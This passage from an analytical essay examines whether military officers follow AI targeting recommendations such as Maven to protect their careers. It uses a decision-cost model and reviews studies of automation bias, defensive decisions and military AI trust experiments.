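Hay's explanation starts with people's tendency to trust sources that seem authoritative. AI software makes statistical predictions look very certain and precise, so a tired commander with too much information may hand over responsibility without realizing it. Fear of legal or career trouble then strengthens that tendency.

Automation bias is an unconscious tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice when the user could have noticed the error. A commander who is protecting a career notices the error, or at least suspects it, and follows the advice anyway. The two cases look the same from outside, but they need different remedies, because training officers to spot errors would help only the commander who missed one.

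A January 2026 essay in War on the Rocks also blames the institution more than the software. According to the essay, doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers treat judgment as an obligation or as "friction to be minimized". It mainly warns that an institution that rewards speed and apparent certainty will end up with AI workflows that narrow the options before a commander knows there was a choice, so the question of overriding the tool never comes up. Hay's career argument applies to a commander who sees the alternative and decides it is too risky personally.

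Hay's argument depends on four conditions he doesn't list. Errors have to be visible to the people who influence promotions, or nobody needs protection. Those people have to compare officers' records closely enough for one error to matter. The institution must have endorsed the tool, because following an unapproved app would add to an officer's trouble. And there has to be a log of the tool's advice, so that an officer who followed it can prove what it was and an investigator can discover if an officer rejected it.

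Hay argues his case without data on careers or any example of an officer whose career survived because of a recommendation or suffered because of an override. He cites research on passing the buck but doesn't name it. It appears to be *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), by Mei, Pang and colleagues, who asked 810 online volunteers to sort facts about food from myths for an imaginary pamphlet on children's health. The volunteers could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation. Those who scored higher on "buckpassing", a questionnaire measure of leaving decisions to others, were more likely to look at the verdict. They also spent less time on the explanations and said they relied more on the AI.

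This result is weak support for a claim about commanders. Hay describes it as if buck-passing followed from heavy reliance on AI, but Mei and colleagues treated buck-passing as the starting point and found a correlation, so their study can't show that AI makes anyone pass the buck. The volunteers' careers weren't at stake either. One statement on the buck-passing scale is "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me", which a modest person could agree with without wanting to escape blame.

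Hay himself wants better evidence, so he asks the Army to run experiments at its combat training centers that vary stress, fatigue, tempo and the way the software presents its advice. Those experiments would teach the Army a lot about automation bias but much less about career protection, unless the officers taking part believed that their senior raters would hear how they had done.

### How far the incentive could move a decision

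A simple model helps work out what Hay's argument implies. Let p be the officer's own estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong. Let F be the harm to the officer's career prospects from following advice that turns out to be wrong, and D the harm to those prospects from overriding advice that turns out to be right. Neither F nor D includes harm to the mission. If Hay is right, D is larger than F.

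Following damages the officer's career only if the advice is wrong, so its expected career cost is p × F. Overriding does so only if the advice is right, so its expected career cost is (1 − p) × D. An officer who cares about nothing except his or her career will follow as long as

p × F < (1 − p) × D, or p < D / (D + F).

If D is 5 and F is 1, the officer follows the tool until p passes 5/6, or about 0.83. At a 70 percent chance that the tool is wrong, the expected harm to the officer's career is 0.7 from following it and 1.5 from overriding it, so the officer approves a recommendation that he or she thinks is probably mistaken. If the two errors did equal harm to the mission and the officer cared only about that, the threshold would be 0.5.

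Most officers presumably care about both. Let H be the harm that either error does to the mission, as the officer weighs it against career costs. The officer now follows as long as

p × (F + H) < (1 − p) × (D + H), or p < (D + H) / (D + F + 2H).

When H is 4, the threshold for overriding the tool falls to 9/14, or about 0.64. The officer who is 70 percent sure that the tool is wrong now overrides it, because the expected loss is 3.5 from following it and 2.7 from overriding it. An officer who is only 60 percent sure still follows it, because the expected loss is 3.0 from following it and 3.6 from overriding it.

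The gap between the officer's line and 0.5 is (D − F) / (2 × (D + F + 2H)). Greater concern for the mission, meaning a larger H, therefore narrows the gap, but the gap is zero only when D equals F. All the numbers are illustrative, and only the relative sizes of D, F and H matter.

| Career cost of overriding right advice (D) | Career cost of following wrong advice (F) | Mission cost of either error (H) | The officer follows until p passes |
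|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.36 |

In the third row, the officer cares so much about the mission that career concerns affect only close calls. In the last row, superiors blame an officer more for following bad advice than for rejecting good advice, so the officer will override advice that has a 60 percent chance of being right. The same incentive that makes officers follow a tool too readily could therefore make them reject it too readily, depending on which mistake their superiors blame more.

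The two errors rarely do equal harm in war. Suppose bombing the wrong building does 12 units of harm and missing a real target does 4. An officer who thought only of the mission would reject a recommended strike once the chance that the building was the wrong one passed 4/16, or 25 percent. Adding the same career costs as before (D = 5, F = 1) raises that threshold to 9/22, or 41 percent. An officer who is 35 percent sure that the building is the wrong one would then approve a strike that he or she would have rejected based on the mission alone.

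This model is a special case of the one McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) developed in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, in which a judge or doctor incurs an extra penalty when a decision goes against an algorithm's recommendation and proves wrong. Setting that penalty to D − F in their formula gives the line above. They proved that a larger penalty makes people follow the recommendation at least as often and can only make decisions worse on average, because it wastes information that the human has and the algorithm lacks. In some settings, people would decide better without a recommendation. The penalty makes no difference to someone who is certain of the answer, but it can matter a great deal when either choice has a high chance of being wrong.

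An intelligence officer might have heard an hour ago that families had moved into a building, while the software was still using last week's imagery. Such information is the main reason to have a human make the decision. But if the report came from a single source and might be false, career risk can sway the uncertain officer's decision.

McLaughlin and Spiess assumed that the human and the algorithm's designer agree on how bad each error is, but noted that if the two disagree, pressure to follow the recommendation may improve decisions. Such pressure could also help officers who overrate their own judgment. An officer who puts p at 0.6 when the true figure is 0.2 will do better by following the tool, even if he cares only about his own interests.

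An officer who keeps rejecting the software's suggested targets may annoy a superior even when every rejection is correct, because the rejections slow the production of new targets. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official says that demand for new targets grows as a conflict goes on. After about two weeks, commanders are working through their target list and want to know how fast staff can produce more.

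Let K be the penalty for overriding the tool, whatever the outcome. The line becomes (D + H + K) / (D + F + 2H). With D at 5, F at 1 and H at 4, a K of 2 raises the line from 0.64 to 0.79. If K reaches 5, the line reaches 1, and the officer follows the tool even when certain that it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess found the same possibility in their version, though they thought it less realistic for the judges and doctors they considered. It seems more realistic in a headquarters where a superior stands behind the officer waiting for targets.

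### Defensive decisions in a German administration

Defensive decision-making means choosing the option that is easiest to defend over the one you judge best. The most useful survey of it among managers is Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer's *C. Y. A.* (2018), short for "cover your ass". It surveyed managers in a large German public administration, which had about 20,000 of them on six levels. The head of the administration's leadership academy emailed an invitation to the heads of sections, who were to pass it down level by level to the lowest managers. The researchers estimated that it reached between 1,500 and 2,700 people, of whom 950 took part.

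On a questionnaire that defined defensive decisions, managers reported how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year "had a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17 percent said at least half of their decisions were defensive. Such decisions were common at every level of the hierarchy.

Artinger and colleagues think the true figure is higher, because people tend to underreport behaviour that makes them look bad, and bosses who expected embarrassing answers may not have passed the invitation on. That is reasonable, but the wording of the question could also have inflated the figure. A manager who made the choice they thought best and also wrote a long memo to justify it could honestly count that decision as having "a defensive component". Managers who were fed up with defensive decisions may also have been more willing to answer.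 The survey shows that many managers admit to protecting themselves in important decisions, but it doesn't establish that a quarter of those decisions were wrong.

Of the managers' examples, 35 percent involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19 percent involved giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague on the team to avoid a confrontation, and parts of the team's services stalled for 16 months. Another hired an internal candidate under pressure from above, despite being fairly confident that an outsider would have done better. Most managers didn't see legal consequences as an important reason. Hay's commander worries about an investigation and a promotion board, but these managers were more often trying to avoid conflict with people they worked with. An officer might follow Maven for the same reason, if the colonel likes it and the rest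 of the staff has already built a plan on it.

The closest parallel to an AI tool in the paper is the management consultant. Artinger and colleagues describe managers who have already made up their minds but hire a consulting firm anyway, so they can blame the firm if things go wrong. The company wastes a fee but still gets the decision the manager believed in. When an officer follows a tool against his or her own judgment, the military also loses the decision the officer believed in, so using a tool for cover could harm the military more than using a consultant for cover harms a company.

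Defensive decisions needn't be cautious. Artinger and colleagues give the example of an investment manager who thinks an asset is overpriced but buys it because everyone else is buying. An officer who approves a strike despite serious doubts, because the software recommended it, may likewise be taking a large military risk to avoid a small personal one. Complaints about zero-defect culture mostly describe timid officers, but when a tool recommends attacks, officers who fear for their careers could be the ones who approve more strikes.

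Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams responded to failure by looking for causes instead of someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and all the factors in the fullest analysis together explained about 13 percent of the variation between managers. Since both measures came from the same questionnaire, unhappy managers might have given gloomy answers to everything. *Coping with uncertainty* (2025), a later experiment that gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organization, provides better evidence of cause and effect. Managers made more defensive decisions when speaking up in the team felt unsafe and the leader also seemed inauthentic, but an authentic leader offset the effect of an unsafe team. If officers respond similarly, two majors under the same promotion rules could treat the same recommendation differently because they work for different colonels.

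A bad strike does much more harm than a bad hire, so H should be larger for officers than for these managers, which moves the line back towards 0.5. But a major who is passed over for promotion can lose a career and a pension, so D is larger too. We can't tell from the German survey which of these differences matters more.

### What the military record supports

Of the four conditions, the military's comparison of officers' records is the best documented, because the Army's cap on top marks and its promotion boards both depend on it.

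Leaders have also endorsed AI tools. Besides making Maven a program of record, the Pentagon has promoted GenAI.mil, a portal launched in December 2025 that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it, he said the department was "pushing all of our chips in" on AI, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force*, writes that the Pentagon "mandated the use" of the portal and that a task force has placed technical experts in operational units. By September 2026, the portal had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to an official cited in Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

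Under its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." (quoted in Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question*, 2026). Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend. An officer could reasonably read that sentence as official permission to trust an imperfect tool.

But much of this endorsement is for office work. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, an adviser from the software company Workday says the department has aimed its AI agents at paperwork and kept them away from "the pointy end of the spear". Major Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, says in the same article that some Marines readily use the portal while others are very hesitant. An order to use a chatbot for memos is weak evidence that a commander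 will suffer for rejecting a target. Maven is much more relevant because it proposes military action, but no public order requires officers to accept its proposals.

Whether errors are visible depends on what the tool recommended. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a judge who jails a harmless defendant may never face criticism, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. A judge who releases someone dangerous against the algorithm's advice is much easier to blame. Military targeting has a similar asymmetry. If an officer wrongly declines a strike the software recommended, the target may drive away without anyone learning of the mistake, whereas a wrongly approved strike may leave bodies and photographs as evidence.

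The model can account for this if we keep D at 5 and F at 1, leave out the mission, and suppose that superiors learn of every wrong strike but only one in five wrongly declined ones. When the tool recommends a strike, the expected penalty for overriding right advice falls from 5 to 1, the same as the penalty for following wrong advice. The officer then overrides the tool once more than 50 percent sure that it is wrong, down from 83 percent, and following it no longer has a career advantage. When the tool advises against a strike, the penalty for overriding right advice stays at 5, because superiors see the wrong strike. The expected penalty for following wrong advice falls to 0.2, so the officer follows the advice until 96 percent sure that it is wrong.

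Hay's argument is therefore strongest for tools that warn officers to hold back. For a tool that recommends targets, the argument depends heavily on whether anyone can later find out which targets an officer rejected. If the software logged rejected recommendations, and one of them turned out to be the launcher that hit an American base, an investigator could look up who had rejected it.

The evidence for such logs is the weakest part of the case. Maven moves detections through a digital workflow, so some record of each step probably exists. No public document seems to show that it keeps the recommendations officers reject, or that a senior rater or promotion board could see them. The closest is *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which urges the government to develop procurement standards for how easily others can monitor these tools.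 That recommendation suggests officers can't yet count on a good record. Logs could also hurt an officer who followed the tool, because "I used the best available system" is a less convincing defense if the record shows the officer approved the recommendation four seconds after it appeared.

Even if all four conditions hold, Hay still needs D to be larger than F, which is an inference. The reasons to believe it come mostly from other professions. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a hiring manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the test scores were good. McLaughlin and Spiess add that people who review a decision usually know how it turned out, which may bias their view of the reasoning even when they try to ignore the outcome. The same applies to a military investigator reviewing a failed override.

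There are also reasons to doubt that D is larger. Lauren Kahn, the former defense official, notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that US policy doesn't absolve humans of responsibility just because a system is autonomous. She expects militaries to write rules assigning responsibility to commanders and operators, as they do when ships run aground. Appearances also matter. According to *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), a worker who always follows AI advice may seem lazy, while one who rarely does may seem hostile to technology. An officer worried about this might want to override the tool occasionally to show independence.

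Having used "the most advanced tool available" may also be a poor defense if nobody had tested the tool for the job. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company's chief worry was that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The military was using the model anyway. An officer who knew this and acted on a recommended target would be relying on the Pentagon's approval rather than on evidence that the tool worked.

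Research on doctors gives another reason to doubt that fear of blame always leads people to follow the machine. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that a physician facing moderate liability may underuse AI because worry about being sued dominates. Under large liability, the physician may overuse it, because the threat of liability also pushes the AI company to make its product more accurate. This mechanism may not carry over to the Army, since an officer's career risk doesn't obviously give Palantir a reason to improve Maven. But the paper does show that raising the stakes for the human can either increase or decrease reliance on AI.

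Hay's two commanders are hypothetical, so they can't settle whether D exceeds F for officers. Bail decisions in Kentucky offer a closer test, as do real cases in which military systems erred or officers overruled them.

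## The case that the tool gives no cover and that officers do not simply defer

Hay's argument works only if superiors are more lenient with an officer who followed the tool and was wrong than with one who overrode it and was wrong. Military rules give them no obvious reason to be, since commanders are responsible whatever advice they took. Some officers are also so wary of new software that they would rather avoid it than use it as cover. Researchers who have shown AI advice to soldiers and cadets have found less blind trust than writers on law and ethics tend to assume.

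### Commanders answer for the advice they take

The US Army's *Army Command Policy* (2025) sets out the long-standing principle that commanders are responsible for everything their units do or fail to do. They can delegate authority to subordinates, but they keep overall responsibility. A commander who bombs the wrong building on a trusted intelligence officer's recommendation is still responsible for the strike, and nothing in the principle makes software a better excuse than a person.

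Similarly, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, points out in an essay for the Modern War Institute that the directive does not specify where and how people should exercise that judgment. The directive covers weapons rather than planning software such as Maven, so it is at most indirect evidence of how the Pentagon would treat an officer who accepted a bad recommendation.

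Santoro believes the directive has nonetheless reinforced an "institutional conservatism" that favours a human override at the moment of action. If he is right, an officer who overrides a recommendation is doing what the institution expects, and should be easier to defend than Hay supposes. But Santoro gives no example of an officer whom this conservatism helped, and he thinks the habit is a mistake. He argues that operators in a hurry have the same information as the system and less ability to process it. He would have the services decide in advance how to balance missed threats against civilian deaths, and build that balance into the software. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of second-guessing single decisions. Under his scheme, an officer who rejected one recommendation would be departing from a policy that superiors had already set, which would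 be much harder to defend.

Command responsibility is also a poor guide to whose career suffers, because it applies to every commander and every decision. A battalion commander answers for lost rifles, drunk drivers and failed inspections, and few officers would reach colonel if each of these ended a career. The rule determines who has to explain a bad outcome, but not how severe the consequences are. In the earlier model, holding commanders equally answerable for both kinds of error adds the same amount to both penalties, which weakens the incentive to follow the tool but doesn't remove it.

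The consequences for an officer depend more on how superiors classify the error. Santoro notes that the armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat in a combat zone to a white van. A soldier who misreads ambiguous signs and bombs a white van carrying civilians faces different consequences from one who acts recklessly.

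Suppose software rates a van a likely threat, a commander approves a strike on it, and the strike kills a family. The commander is responsible, but the rating is some evidence that a reasonable person could have made the same mistake. Now suppose the software had rated the van harmless and the commander struck it anyway. The deaths are the same and command responsibility applies equally, but the second commander looks worse because the investigator has a record of an ignored warning.

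Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College expects that following a machine's recommendations would give leaders little protection if a war then failed. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), he writes that they would probably face consequences ranging from censure to removal from office or command. This is a prediction, for which he cites a 2016 work. It concerns lost wars, where the public wants someone to blame, whereas a single bad strike may never become public. Lushenko also doesn't compare these leaders with those who rejected a machine's recommendation and then lost, which is the comparison Hay's argument depends on.

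An officer might also feel protected by the tool when it gives no protection. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Ned Dobos and other Australian researchers, describes "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine to spare themselves guilt or shame. They can then share the burden with the system, or with the chain of command that authorised it. As with the zero-defect mentality, the belief alone can affect what an officer does, whether or not an investigator would accept the excuse.

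The principle also applies most directly to commanders, while staff officers do much of the daily work with a tool like Maven. A major on the staff has to satisfy a colonel before any investigator gets involved. A colonel who expects to answer for everything might insist that the staff check each recommendation carefully, or might prefer that nobody depart from the tool without asking first, much as Kissel's commanders did in the 1990s.

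Speed further weakens the formal rule that somebody is responsible. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, a legal article by Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, warns that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight and accountability. If an officer had a minute to approve a target and no way to check it, a fair-minded superior might hesitate to call the approval negligent.

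No public study seems to have followed commanders after bad decisions and compared those who had taken official advice with those who had rejected it. Without such a study, command responsibility gives good reason to doubt that a recommendation would excuse an officer completely, but only weak support for the idea that it wouldn't help at all.

### Officers who would rather avoid the tool

For an officer afraid of mistakes, avoiding new software is a simpler way to stay safe than following it. A unit that plans the way it always has attracts little attention. If it tries a new program that fails during a large exercise, everyone knows who wanted to try it.

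Pentagon leaders in 2025 and 2026 treated slow adoption as the greater danger, most plainly in the January 2026 AI strategy. *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare* (Lorber, 2026) describes a shift from limited uses of AI to a doctrine that makes it a foundation of the chain of command, intelligence work and multi-theatre planning.

If slowness is the greater danger, an officer who waits for a proven tool harms the force. That harm goes unrecorded, while a failed trial can be traced to a date and a person. Advocates of adoption can therefore repeat the old complaint about zero-defect culture. If leaders punish every failed experiment, their subordinates will stop experimenting, and the force will be slow to learn what AI can do.

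The Marines who hesitated to use GenAI.mil are some evidence of this wariness. Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that service members overall questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-peer adversary. In his later article, he says military organisations tend to be conservative about new equipment, especially when it threatens existing missions, so senior officers may be primed to distrust AI. He also warns that users can be so sceptical that they keep intervening and lose the system's benefit.

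Doubts expressed in a survey are weaker evidence than a refusal to use the software. None of these sources shows that the doubters feared for their careers, and some may have doubted the software because they had seen it make mistakes. Lushenko himself notes that officers may have no choice about adopting AI if policymakers and senior commanders want it.

Even so, a fearful officer could plausibly avoid a tool when it is new and cling to it later. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites research that found people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Using a new tool is an action, while carrying on as before looks like doing nothing, so an officer who wants to avoid blame leaves the tool alone.

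Once the tool is routine, the staff builds its plan in the software, the commander's briefing starts from the software's map, and a recommendation goes through unless someone stops it. Accepting the recommendation then looks like doing nothing, while overriding it is an action that somebody has to explain. An officer who used to avoid the tool will therefore start following it, without having become any braver or more timid. The Army's new Maven courses and the Marine Corps' situation reports are steps towards making the tool routine.

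Superiors can bring about this change without ordering it. Lushenko suggests that some trust in AI is performative, meaning that people show it because others expect them to, and that users sometimes decide whether to trust a system by watching colleagues use it. He expects the effect to be strong in the military, where leaders set the culture. For example, a captain who sees the colonel praise quick approvals at every briefing can tell that the colonel wants more of them.

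How the command defines success also matters. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that once people associate success with the speed and scale of targeting, there is less room to deliberate and human judgment risks becoming procedural. CSET, Probasco's research centre at Georgetown, similarly warns that organisations may over-rely on these tools because they seem easy to use. It thinks this is especially likely to lead to poor decisions in extreme situations, when people will tolerate more risk.

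Units will presumably reach this point at different times. A headquarters that has used Maven daily through a war may already treat an override as odd, while a reserve unit that has just received its accounts may still treat the software as an experiment. Hay's argument fits the headquarters much better than the reserve unit. A service could check this by comparing units that received the tool at different times. If career fear works as described, officers in the newer units should mostly leave the software unused, and officers in the older ones should increasingly accept recommendations they privately doubted. Usage figures alone would not reveal the second effect, because an officer who ignores the tool's advice may log in as often as one who follows it.

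### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin provide some of the best evidence on how future US officers respond to AI advice. They studied whether cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, were more or less prone to automation bias than similar civilians. They also measured algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

In May 2025 the director of a required international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for 0.1 percent of the course's points. The comparison group came from a survey that Horowitz and Kahn ran in nine countries in 2022, and consisted of the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

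Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. After they answered, an AI algorithm or a human analyst usually offered an identification, and they could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and their first answer stood.

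The researchers randomly described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing them, and they also randomized whether its advice was right. The main results use only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, because in the harder rounds a hidden feature could make the answer impossible to check.

| Measure | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
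| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Average score in practice | 77 percent | 52 percent |
| Easier rounds with an AI adviser | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9 percent) | 143 (9.0 percent) |
| Did not change their answer on right advice from the AI | 229 (44.4 percent) | 718 (45.1 percent) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, a statistically significant difference. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, by Kahn and colleagues' measure. The researchers conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, meaning that their trust in the adviser matched its reliability more closely.

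The cadets' 3.9 percent is apparently a share of all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The table lists 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 expected from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions. If the AI was wrong half the time, the cadets followed about 8 percent of its wrong advice and the civilians about 18 percent. The paper's statistical model, which uses only the rounds with wrong advice, gives almost the same results, at 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

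The same correction makes the figure for rejected advice hard to believe. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, 229 rejections would mean that people who scored 77 percent in practice turned down good advice 89 percent of the time. The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then got the same answer from the AI had nothing to change, and was probably counted as rejecting right advice. The 44.4 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of distrust, and the paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is weak evidence of it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

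The finding about wrong advice is stronger, but it may have a simpler cause than good calibration. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice on a question with two possible answers, so many were more or less guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took part, and ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

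Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' results, but concede they can't prove it. The academy teaches all cadets about AI, and they scored higher than the civilians on AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. They were more positive about its benefits but less likely to agree that it is more accurate than people. However, a participant's background in AI had no detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice. If lessons about AI were responsible, one might expect the participants who knew most about it to do better. Other features of West Point, such as whom it admits or how it teaches cadets to stand by a decision, could explain the difference just as well.

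Cadets were also less willing than civilians to change their answers in general, but the paper gives two sets of figures for this. Its table of averages shows that cadets changed their answer in 14 percent of the rounds with advice and civilians in 23 percent. The text gives rates of 6.5 and 11.6 percent, about half as large, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The text gives the civilians' rate as 12.1 percent with AI advisers and 11.1 percent with human ones. With about the same number of rounds for each, the overall rate should be about 11.6 percent, but the table gives 23 percent, which is close to the sum of the two. The researchers probably divided the changes made after each kind of advice by all the rounds with any adviser. The cadets' figures fit this explanation less well, since they add up to 12.6 percent rather than 14.

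This affects the most interesting result for a sanctioned tool. According to the text, cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The true rates may be closer to 17 and 9 percent, but either way the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made no significant difference to them. The civilians barely responded to the testing claim.

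Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, and outside an experiment it usually makes sense to give more weight to a tested system. But they had randomized the accuracy of the advice separately from the description, so the cadets were giving more weight to an "extensively tested" adviser that was no more likely to be right. An officer might follow Maven for the same reason, taking the Pentagon's approval as evidence that somebody has checked the software. That officer would be deferring to the institution in good faith, without thinking about promotion.

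Real tools also differ from the experiment in how often they are right. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The adviser in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, and an attentive participant could see that in the easier rounds. Users would have far less reason to check a system that had been right for months.

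The cadets had nothing to lose, which is the largest gap in this evidence on career protection. No superior saw their answers or had recommended the adviser, and they earned credit just for completing the survey. A cadet who rejected correct advice didn't have to explain why to anyone. Cadets also hold no command and have yet to face a promotion board. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants, officers from other services, and mid- and late-career officers.

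Good calibration wouldn't disprove Hay's argument, since the commander he describes may follow advice despite suspecting it is wrong. An experiment without consequences can show whether people notice bad advice. To learn whether they would also reject it, researchers would have to give some participants a superior who favoured the tool and would see their overrides.

Kahn and colleagues come close to this point when they warn in their conclusion that standard operating procedures might instruct personnel to trust algorithms more than their accuracy warrants. They would blame the senior leaders who wrote those procedures, since the operator would be following instructions rather than showing automation bias. They suggest testing this in laboratory experiments with teams. Career pressure could have the same effect without any written procedure, which would make it harder to find.

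### Civilians, soldiers and senior officers

The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a much larger experiment on the same task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to see whether people who knew more about AI relied on it more or less.

Reliance on the algorithm first rose with background in AI and then fell. People with the least background had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from an algorithm. The chance peaked at 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it. They also found that people who did well during practice changed their answers less,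 and that harder rounds made everyone more likely to change.

A service that gives everyone one short, basic course might therefore leave a Marine who knew nothing about AI knowing just enough to trust it too readily. But the curve is fairly shallow, and it compares different people at one moment rather than the same people before and after training. It also measures how often people changed their answers, and changing an answer is sensible when the advice is good. A course on the weaknesses of one particular tool could well have a different effect from general familiarity with AI.

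Experiments in Israel used a task much closer to Maven's. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that the military uses in targeting. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

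This finding counts strongly against the view that soldiers approve whatever the computer suggests, but less strongly against the view that they protect themselves. The participants were most reluctant to rely on the software when a wrong approval would kill the most bystanders and attract the most attention. They may have been thinking of the bystanders or of how the decision would look afterwards, and an experiment of this kind can't easily distinguish these motives. If some were protecting themselves, they evidently thought a machine's recommendation would be a worse defense than a human's, the opposite of what Hay predicts.

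One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the participants had been more careful than usual because researchers were watching. The reader quoted the paper's reference to reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants. Those reports suggested that many operators trusted it enough to approve targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think this early reporting was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders would accept. If so, an operator who approved a doubtful target may have been following the commanders' rule without particularly trusting the machine. Training that operator to be more sceptical would do little good unless the rule changed too.

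The Australian experiment by Dobos and colleagues found neither deference nor aversion. They showed 81 trainee officers video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot with a remotely controlled weapon. Some clips had no labels, while others had labels like those of AI software that identifies objects on a screen, some of them wrong. Neither the right labels nor the wrong ones detectably changed the decisions, apparently because the trainees trusted their own eyes.

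With 81 people watching 12 clips each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also had a direct view of the person they might shoot, which many users of Maven lack. An officer looking at a marked building on a map, with a recommendation based on intelligence from several sources, can't tell whether the recommendation is right by looking more closely. Automation bias and career pressure both have more room to influence decisions when officers can check less for themselves.

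Lushenko's experiment is the only one of these with senior American officers, most of them aged 36 to 55. In October 2023 he asked students at the Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology against a peer adversary. Each officer rated nine randomly generated scenarios, which varied in details such as the technology's precision and purpose, who regulated it, and the number of civilian deaths.

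The officers' average trust, on a scale from zero to one, was 0.70 when the technology had the highest precision in the study and 0.59 when it had the lowest. They trusted it more for gathering intelligence or protecting troops than for strikes, and more when people kept some control. In Lushenko's view, these results contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically.

The officers also trusted the technology more when it came under international regulation. Lushenko had expected this, partly because officers learn to obey the laws of war. He also suggested that broad oversight could help "diffuse accountability" for unintended consequences, particularly civilian casualties, but his experiment didn't test that explanation. If it is right, even discerning officers may value official approval partly because it spreads the blame.

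The officers were rating imaginary technologies, however, and had no recommendation to accept or reject, so their ratings don't show how they would respond to a real one. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, called it a serious problem that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them. An officer who did so would appear suitably sceptical in a survey like his, but the unit's records would show only the approval.

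## What court and laboratory evidence shows about official recommendations as cover

The cadets and soldiers in these experiments risked nothing by rejecting the machine's advice, but the public may blame American bail judges if a defendant they release commits a violent crime. These judges decide whether someone who has just been arrested may go home to wait for trial or must first put up money. In many places, they receive a recommendation from an official risk-scoring tool, which they can reject.

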